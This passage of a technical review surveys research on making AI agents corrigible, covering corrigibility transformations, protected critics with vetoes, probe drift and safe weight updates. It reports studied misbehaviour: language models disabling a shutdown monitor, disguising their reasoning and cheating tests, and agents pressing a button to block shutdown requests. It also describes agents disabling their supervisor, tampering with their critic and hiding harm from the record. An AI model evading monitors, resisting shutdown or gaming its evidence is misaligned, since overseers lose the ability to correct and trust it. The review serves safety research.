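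Nayebi also considers an agent whose utilities an attacker has overwritten. No algorithm can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave, because it would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program ever stops and is known to be unsolvable. An agent can still be tested over a limited number of steps. The test in the July 2025 proof runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass.

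### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Nayebi's guarantee requires an agent that barely looks ahead. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with an agent that does not look ahead at all and uses a critic to supply the foresight. The method, which Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto first published in 2025, turns an existing goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist correction.

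In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target on a grid. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to the side disables such requests. If designers forbid the agent to refuse, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

The transformation changes the agent's choices and rewards in three steps:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any request, so it no longer has a reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
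2. A critic estimates the long-run value of each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses. This estimate becomes the agent's immediate reward, whether or not it actually refuses.
3. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting. Its discount is set to 0, so it cares only about the reward for its current choice.

With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices look like this:

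| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request. The bonus can be tiny because it never has to outweigh the task. Both ways of going straight receive the same task value, so there is no equivalent of Nayebi's weight gaps. The agent also doesn't need approval for every step. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, it performs as well as the original agent until a request arrives. One weakness is that the agent is still indifferent between preventing requests and allowing them when it loses nothing by preventing them.

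Hudson tested the method directly on deference in a grid world with two kinds of shutdown tile, where the agent was supposed to disable the unauthorized kind and obey the authorized one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, but agents almost never did if they were trained in the standard way, rewarded for accepting updates, or programmed always to accept them. In a second grid world, where the update changed which fruit the agent picked, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

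Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their prompts. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With the original goal, models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92.2% of cases, so they were easier to stop but not better behaved. This experiment shows that models can follow a description of the goal, but Hudson did not train them on the goal or use a critic head.

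### When the actor can change its critic

In a trained version, the critic would be a second head on the same network as the actor. Hudson sees this as a benefit because both heads work from the same information, so the critic's predictions can represent what the actor believes. In a comment on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson explains that the critic would train the actor through advantages, using the average predicted value of several sampled actions as the baseline.

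The critic's output is now the reward, so an actor that has learned to care about the reward number itself has a reason to tamper with the critic. Suppose one of its available actions is to edit the critic so that it always outputs 1,000. Hudson addresses this by giving the reward after the agent selects an action but before it carries the action out. The unedited critic therefore scores the edit, at, say, 3, compared with 10 for going straight to the target. With a discount of 0, the later rewards of 1,000 don't affect the agent's choice, so it goes to the target. But if training produced an actor with a discount of 0.9, the edit would be worth at least 900.

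Because training rewards the critic for accurate predictions, it might also steer the actor toward actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson suggests making two critics compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

Hudson's proof covers tampering that the agent chooses as an action, but not changes that training makes to the weights. For example, if the actor and critic share a trunk, each update to the actor can shift the features the critic uses to compute the reward.

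## Balogh's agent with a protected critic on a changing network

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, by Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary, describes an agent that rejects any change to its shared layers that would damage its critic too much. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. The protected critic measures care, meaning how an action affects a person who needs help. It does not measure deference, and the agent has no drive to accept correction or shutdown. Designers could try to protect a deference critic in the same way, but Balogh did not test one.

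### A world of thirsty people

The agent lives in a small simulated world where people sometimes ask for water. It has two steps to serve each request, and the water may be clean or poisoned. At each step it can give someone water, replace the water, do its own task for a reward of r, or do a faster version of the task, which earns r + 1 but uses up the time left for the request. Giving clean water to the person who asked earns 3 points of thanks.

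Balogh divides the agent into three parts:

1. A fixed vocabulary of harm grades what happens to people. Poisoning scores 0, a missed request scores 0.2, and anything harmless scores 1.
2. A care critic uses these grades to score every available action from 0 to 1. A gradient firewall keeps the agent's own reward from changing the critic.
3. A policy learns from the agent's own reward and chooses actions, subject to a veto.

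The veto removes every action that scores below 0.5. If every action scores below 0.5, it keeps only those with the highest score, so the agent does as little harm as it can. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest value under its policy.

Early in training, a supervising network (Balogh calls it the mother) checks the actions the agent proposes. If a proposal is harmful, the agent's episode ends without reward and the supervisor carries out the right action instead. If the supervisor corrected the mistake but let the agent keep its task reward, the agent would do better by neglecting people whenever the task reward was larger than the reward from being thanked. The care critic learns to reproduce the supervisor's scores, and then the supervisor is removed.

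### A critic that looks ahead

Suppose someone has asked for water, two steps remain, and the water is poisoned.

| Action | Immediate grade | Care score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |

The agent's own task harms nobody at first. But it leaves one step and poisoned water, so the agent will have to either poison someone or miss the request. The better of these scores 0.2, so the task scores 0.2 too, and only replacing the water passes the veto. In general, the target for the care score is

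g(s, a) = min{grade(s, a), min over s′ of max over a′ of g(s′, a′)}

This is the lower of the immediate grade and the best grade the agent can still guarantee afterwards, whichever possible next state s′ occurs. Unlike an ordinary value head, which estimates an average, it describes the worst case, so high grades cannot offset low ones.

The formula also makes the sole-control assumption that misled the heads in the Ms. Pac-Man design, but here the veto makes the assumption true.

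### Why a large enough reward defeats a penalty

A simpler design would subtract a penalty c from the agent's reward whenever it harms someone. If the agent can either help a person and get a reward of R in thanks, or neglect them for a task and get r − c, it will neglect them once r exceeds R + c. When R is 3, a penalty of 10 fails if the task's reward r is more than 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails if r is more than 1,003.

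Another option is a multiplicative gate, which multiplies the whole value of a harmful action, including later rewards, by a number g between 0 and 1. Suppose r is so large that the thanks hardly matter. In Balogh's world, an agent that serves an urgent request can then expect later rewards worth about 14.5r. Neglecting the request adds r now, for a total of 15.5r before the gate is applied. The gate reduces this to 14.0r at g = 0.9, so the agent helps, but only to 14.7r at g = 0.95, so it neglects the request. The agent helps when g is below 14.5/15.5, or about 0.936.

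Below that point, a steady increase in r cannot overcome the gate, because it also increases what the agent stands to lose. A large one-off reward for a harmful action can still overcome it. When the task gives 1 point per step, that reward has to exceed 36 points if g is 0.5, and 3,391 points if g is 0.01.

No value, however high, can outweigh a veto, because a veto removes the action before the agent compares values. Balogh proves that if permitted actions keep their ordinary values and those values have no limit, the only rule that always prevents forbidden actions is to give them a value of minus infinity. A finite penalty can be enough when values are bounded. If they all lie between −10 and 10, any penalty above 20 works, since the worst case compares a permitted action worth −10 with a forbidden one worth 10. Nayebi's weight gaps rely on such a bound.

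The veto still depends on a correct critic, and it has to run whenever the agent acts. In one of Balogh's tests, none of the five agents with the veto poisoned anyone. Without the veto, three did, even though their critics were correct, because a policy can keep harmful habits. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) warns that blocking unsafe actions at execution may hide that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely.

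### Penalties in networks with shared layers

Penalties can also make a network avoid an action in places where it is valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which some actions are possible only in certain places. An agent that tries to go downstairs where there are no stairs learns to avoid that action. Because its layers are shared, it also becomes less likely to go downstairs when it reaches a staircase.

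An agent's willingness to accept shutdown could weaken in the same way. If designers penalize the agent for stopping during thousands of ordinary tasks, it may become less likely to stop on the rare occasion someone asks it to. A mask avoids this problem by removing invalid actions, as a veto does. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) also found that masks kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find their first reward.

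However, masking alone doesn't train the network to recognize when an action is valid. In Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments, the features for valid and invalid situations had a correlation of about 0.8 under masking alone. Training the network to predict validity reduced this to about 0.4. The agent could then score 43.2 using its own predictions, compared with 43.9 using the supplied mask. This supports Balogh's choice to train a critic as well as impose a veto, although the predictions were about the rules of a game, not harm.

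### When another source trains the critic

Even behind the gradient firewall, a critic may need to keep learning to correct faults in its initial rule. Balogh gave agents an initial rule that was too cautious in one respect and failed to forbid a harmful action. A frozen critic kept both faults. A critic that learned only from what happened to people corrected both, raising the overcautious score to between 0.98 and 1 and lowering the score of the harmful action to 0. When the agent's own reward also trained the critic, the excess caution disappeared, but in four of five runs the agent exploited the missing prohibition.

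How much influence from another source is too much? Suppose a fraction f of the training weight comes from a source that gives every action a score of 1. If the correct grade is ℓ, the critic's score settles at the weighted average

(1 − f)ℓ + f

A missed request has a grade of 0.2, so its score becomes 0.2 + 0.8f. It reaches the veto threshold of 0.5 when f = 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. Poisoning has a grade of 0, so its score is f, and it passes the veto when f = 50%. Balogh's trained networks matched these predictions to within 0.003.

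In another test, the critic already had correct scores when the approving source was added. When that source supplied 25% of the weight, the score for missing a request rose from 0.2 to 0.4, but no decision changed. At 37.5%, the score approached 0.5 without reaching it, and the veto held for all 1,500 updates. At 40%, protection failed after 27 updates, and at 55% after 11. Wrong choices did not exceed one in a thousand until 129 to 535 updates after that, when the policy had learned to take actions the veto no longer blocked. Engineers tracking the critic's scores could therefore have seen the problem before the agent's behavior changed.

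A supervisor who approves everything would contaminate a deference critic in the same way. The share of the weight that such a source can safely supply depends on how severely designers grade each violation. If they graded skipping a minor approval at 0.4, it would pass the veto once the approving source supplied a sixth of the weight.

The agent may also be able to corrupt the evidence. Balogh added an action that hid a person's unmet need from the record. A critic trained on the record learned to rate hiding highly, and the agent did it at almost every step. Recorded harm was zero, but actual harm was 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level. A critic trained on the person's actual state kept harm at the unavoidable level. A deference critic would likewise need evidence beyond the agent's own report that the agent had obeyed.

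A similar problem can arise in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, that made the model noticeably more eager to please users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. In this case, the competing signals were used to train a policy, and OpenAI did not measure a share that could be compared with Balogh's thresholds.

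In a large model, counting training examples may not reveal f. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one language model can pass a hidden trait to another solely by scoring the second model's answers. Such transfer may be fragile, though. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer through training text depended on a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and that it disappeared when training could change the whole model.

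### Testing each change to the shared layers

In Balogh's simplest agent, the critic stores a separate score for each of 27 kinds of situation and action, so other training cannot change those scores. A critic on a shared trunk is more vulnerable because its readout, the final layer that turns features into the critic's output, can become outdated as the features change.

Researchers have seen this in language models with simple readouts called linear probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful answers during further training, even though the features still distinguished them from harmless ones well enough for a newly fitted probe to work. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps, but that a simple transformation of the features restored them.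 It also describes training that erased the information, so that even new probes became less accurate. Drift is not inevitable, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts can still work on a model's successors.

Balogh's rule repairs the readout when it can and rejects the change when it cannot:

1. Training on other tasks proposes a change to the shared layers.
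2. The rule looks for the readout with the smallest weights that still gives the right verdict on every protected example, with a fixed margin.
3. If the readout's size is within a fixed limit, the agent adopts the change and the new readout together.
4. Otherwise, the rule halves the change and tries again. If every attempt fails, the agent keeps its old layers and readout.

The size limit makes the test useful. Suppose the readout can have a norm of at most 3, where the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, including its constant term. It must give a permitted action a score of at least 0.3 and a forbidden one at most −0.3, so the two scores must differ by at least 0.6. A readout of norm 3 can turn a distance d between two sets of features into a score difference of at most 3d, so the features of permitted and forbidden actions must stay at least 0.6/3 = 0.2 apart.

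That distance is necessary but may not be enough. If each action has a single feature, and the two values are 0.1 and −0.1, a weight of 3 gives the required scores. If the values are 1.1 and 0.9, the distance is the same, but the readout also needs a constant term of −3. The readout's norm is then √18, or about 4.2, so the rule rejects the change.

For any number of examples, Balogh gives an exact condition. Add a 1 to each list of features to represent the constant term, and reverse every sign in the lists for forbidden actions. Let ρ be the shortest distance from zero to any weighted average of these lists, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A suitable readout exists exactly when

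Bρ ≥ m

where B is the size limit and m is the margin. In the example, B is 3 and m is 0.3, so ρ has to be at least 0.1. It is 0.1 for the first pair of features and about 0.07 for the second.

Without the size limit, the readout could separate almost identical features, but a tiny disturbance could then reverse its verdict. With these numbers, any disturbance smaller than 0.3/3 = 0.1 leaves the verdict unchanged. The repaired readout still gives only a verdict, so a supervisor can see that the critic forbids an action but not whether it predicts a missed request or a poisoning.

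### The speech experiment

Balogh tested the rule in the water world and in a second world where the agent answers people's requests. In the second world, the agent can prepare a private draft, then say it or replace it. One word causes harm only if the agent says it to someone.

The critic shared 64 hidden units with a second head that was learning another task. Balogh added a training goal that pulled the features for harmful and harmless speech together. The protected examples covered all 27 kinds of situation and action in the water world and 21 in the speech world. Training generated 120 candidate updates for each of three networks with different starting weights.

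With the test in place, all three networks kept every protected verdict, and their error on the other task fell by between 78% and 87%. Without readout repair, the networks peaked at 18, 6 and 4 wrong verdicts during training. At the end, one network forbade every action in 126 of the 162 situations in which the agent had to choose, and another did so in 18. The third permitted 18 harmful speech choices. A damaged deference critic could also leave an agent unable to act.

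Protection slowed learning when the goals conflicted. In one run, the 45th proposed update would have left a margin of at most 0.497, below the required 0.5. The rule completely rejected 72 of that run's 120 updates. A stricter method, which kept the readout fixed and adjusted only the proposed changes, also preserved the verdicts but rejected 108 to 112 updates per run.

Balogh then ran each protected network from 162 starting situations, 486 episodes in total. All 270 speech episodes ended with a completed response and no harmful word. No episode involved avoidable harm. In 54 of the 216 water episodes, it was already too late to help safely, and the agent missed the request instead of poisoning someone. The agent used only its learned critic, without consulting an exact model of the world.

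The same starting situations allow a comparison with other forms of veto, when the agent's own task paid 60 points:

| Method | Starts that led to avoidable harm, out of 162 | Average return from its own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 144 | 68.67 |
| Veto based on immediate harm | 18 | 35.52 |
| Exact veto that looks ahead | 0 | 22.73 |
| Learned, protected critic | 0 for each network | 22.73 |

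The learned critic matched the exact veto in every case. Care reduced the agent's return by about two-thirds, which gives some idea of the pressure on the veto. But each episode lasted at most two actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks.

### Setting safe limits before training

Designers could instead work out in advance which changes to the weights are safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around a model's current weights in which every model meets a chosen requirement. If an update takes the weights outside this region, their method moves them back. Anisimov and colleagues apply this approach to agents. It protects the policy itself, so no veto is needed when the agent acts.

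They trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained them on a lake with the holes in different places. All the methods below reached the goal every time on the new lake. The table shows how safely the agents behaved when they returned to the first lake.

| Further training | Dangerous positions with a safe choice | Trips without an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
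| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Updates kept inside the safe region | 100% | 100% |

A strong enough reward can outweigh a penalty on weight changes, just as it can outweigh a penalty on harmful actions. The safe region is a firm limit, but calculating it for these agents requires a complete list of dangerous situations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested larger problems, including image recognition and hate-speech detection. When a requirement concerns a whole population of inputs, they can check only a sample, so the guarantee has some probability of failing.

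### The agent may switch off its supervisor

The agent failed a separate test, which is the result most relevant to deference. Balogh gave it an action that disabled the supervisor during early training. The supervisor would then no longer end the agent's episodes, so the agent could work on its own task forever.

Keeping the supervisor means spending some steps on other people's requests, for a reward of R instead of r. Disabling it costs one step, after which every step earns r. If p is the chance of a new request at each step, the two choices are equally good when

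R/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, this is 0.4287/0.525, or about 0.82. The agent prefers to disable the supervisor when the reward for care is less than about 82% of the task reward. With thanks of 3, that happens when the task reward exceeds about 3.7. At a task reward of 6, all five agents frequently disabled the supervisor.

Agents whose supervisor only corrected their mistakes almost never did this. They had little reason to, because the supervisor did the helping for them, but they also failed to learn care. Agents learned care better when the supervisor ended episodes, but this also gave them a motive to remove the supervisor.

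The care critic does not prevent this, because the vocabulary of harm covers people who need water but not the supervisor's ability to intervene. Care can also conflict with shutdown. If someone told the agent to stop while another person was waiting for water, stopping would mean a missed request with a score of 0.2, and the veto would block stopping as long as the agent could still help.

Designers could add deference to the vocabulary. If refusing a shutdown request or disabling a supervisor were graded 0, stopping would score 0.2 in the same conflict and continuing would score 0, so the rule for unavoidable harm would select stopping. Balogh did not test such a vocabulary. It would also have to cover indirect resistance, such as persuading the supervisor to leave.

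### What the designer has to supply

Balogh supplies a role code that determines which situations the agent treats as alike, so the agent does not discover this for itself. The code describes whether someone needs help, whether the water is clean, how much time remains and how the proposed action relates to the person. It leaves out names, so the scores learned in a world with two people worked without further training in one with 128.

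The code fails when it omits something that matters. If two people are waiting for clean water and only two steps remain, the agent has to start helping at once. The original code records only one request, so the critic wrongly lets the agent do its own task first. A limited supply of water causes a similar error because the code does not record that the agent is about to give the last glass to the wrong person. The readout test cannot detect such mistakes because it only checks whether new verdicts match the ones on its list, even if those are wrong.

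Balogh also supplies a successor model, which gives the possible outcomes of each action. The look-ahead scores are only as accurate as this model. If the model omitted the fact that a routine software change would disable the agent's off switch, the agent could give that change a perfect deference score.

### Moving to a large network

A language model would have to work out the roles from what it reads, recognizing that "hold off for now" and "don't send that yet" both withdraw permission and that an action several steps later would violate those instructions. Balogh's guarantee extends beyond the protected examples only if every situation with the same role produces the same features. The supplied code ensures this in the experiments. Nobody can list every conversation in which a large model should defer, so its developers would have to test a sample and accept a weaker, statistical guarantee.

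They would also need another way to keep task training from changing the critic. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses masks to control which weights each training example can change. The method confined abilities to chosen parts of a network even when applied to only some of the relevant examples. A deference critic could have its own part of the network, but it would still need features from the rest of the model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety and other skills were entangled in the language models they examined.

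The readout test is easier to transfer because it allows some sharing. Developers could refit a deference readout at regular checkpoints and reject any checkpoint where the readout needed excessively large weights. This would take less computation than testing every update, but damage could go unnoticed between checkpoints. The developers would also have to keep the test, the protected examples and the veto out of the agent's control. Balogh's theorems assume that the update rule and the veto stay intact, and a coding agent that helps maintain its own training software might be able to change both.
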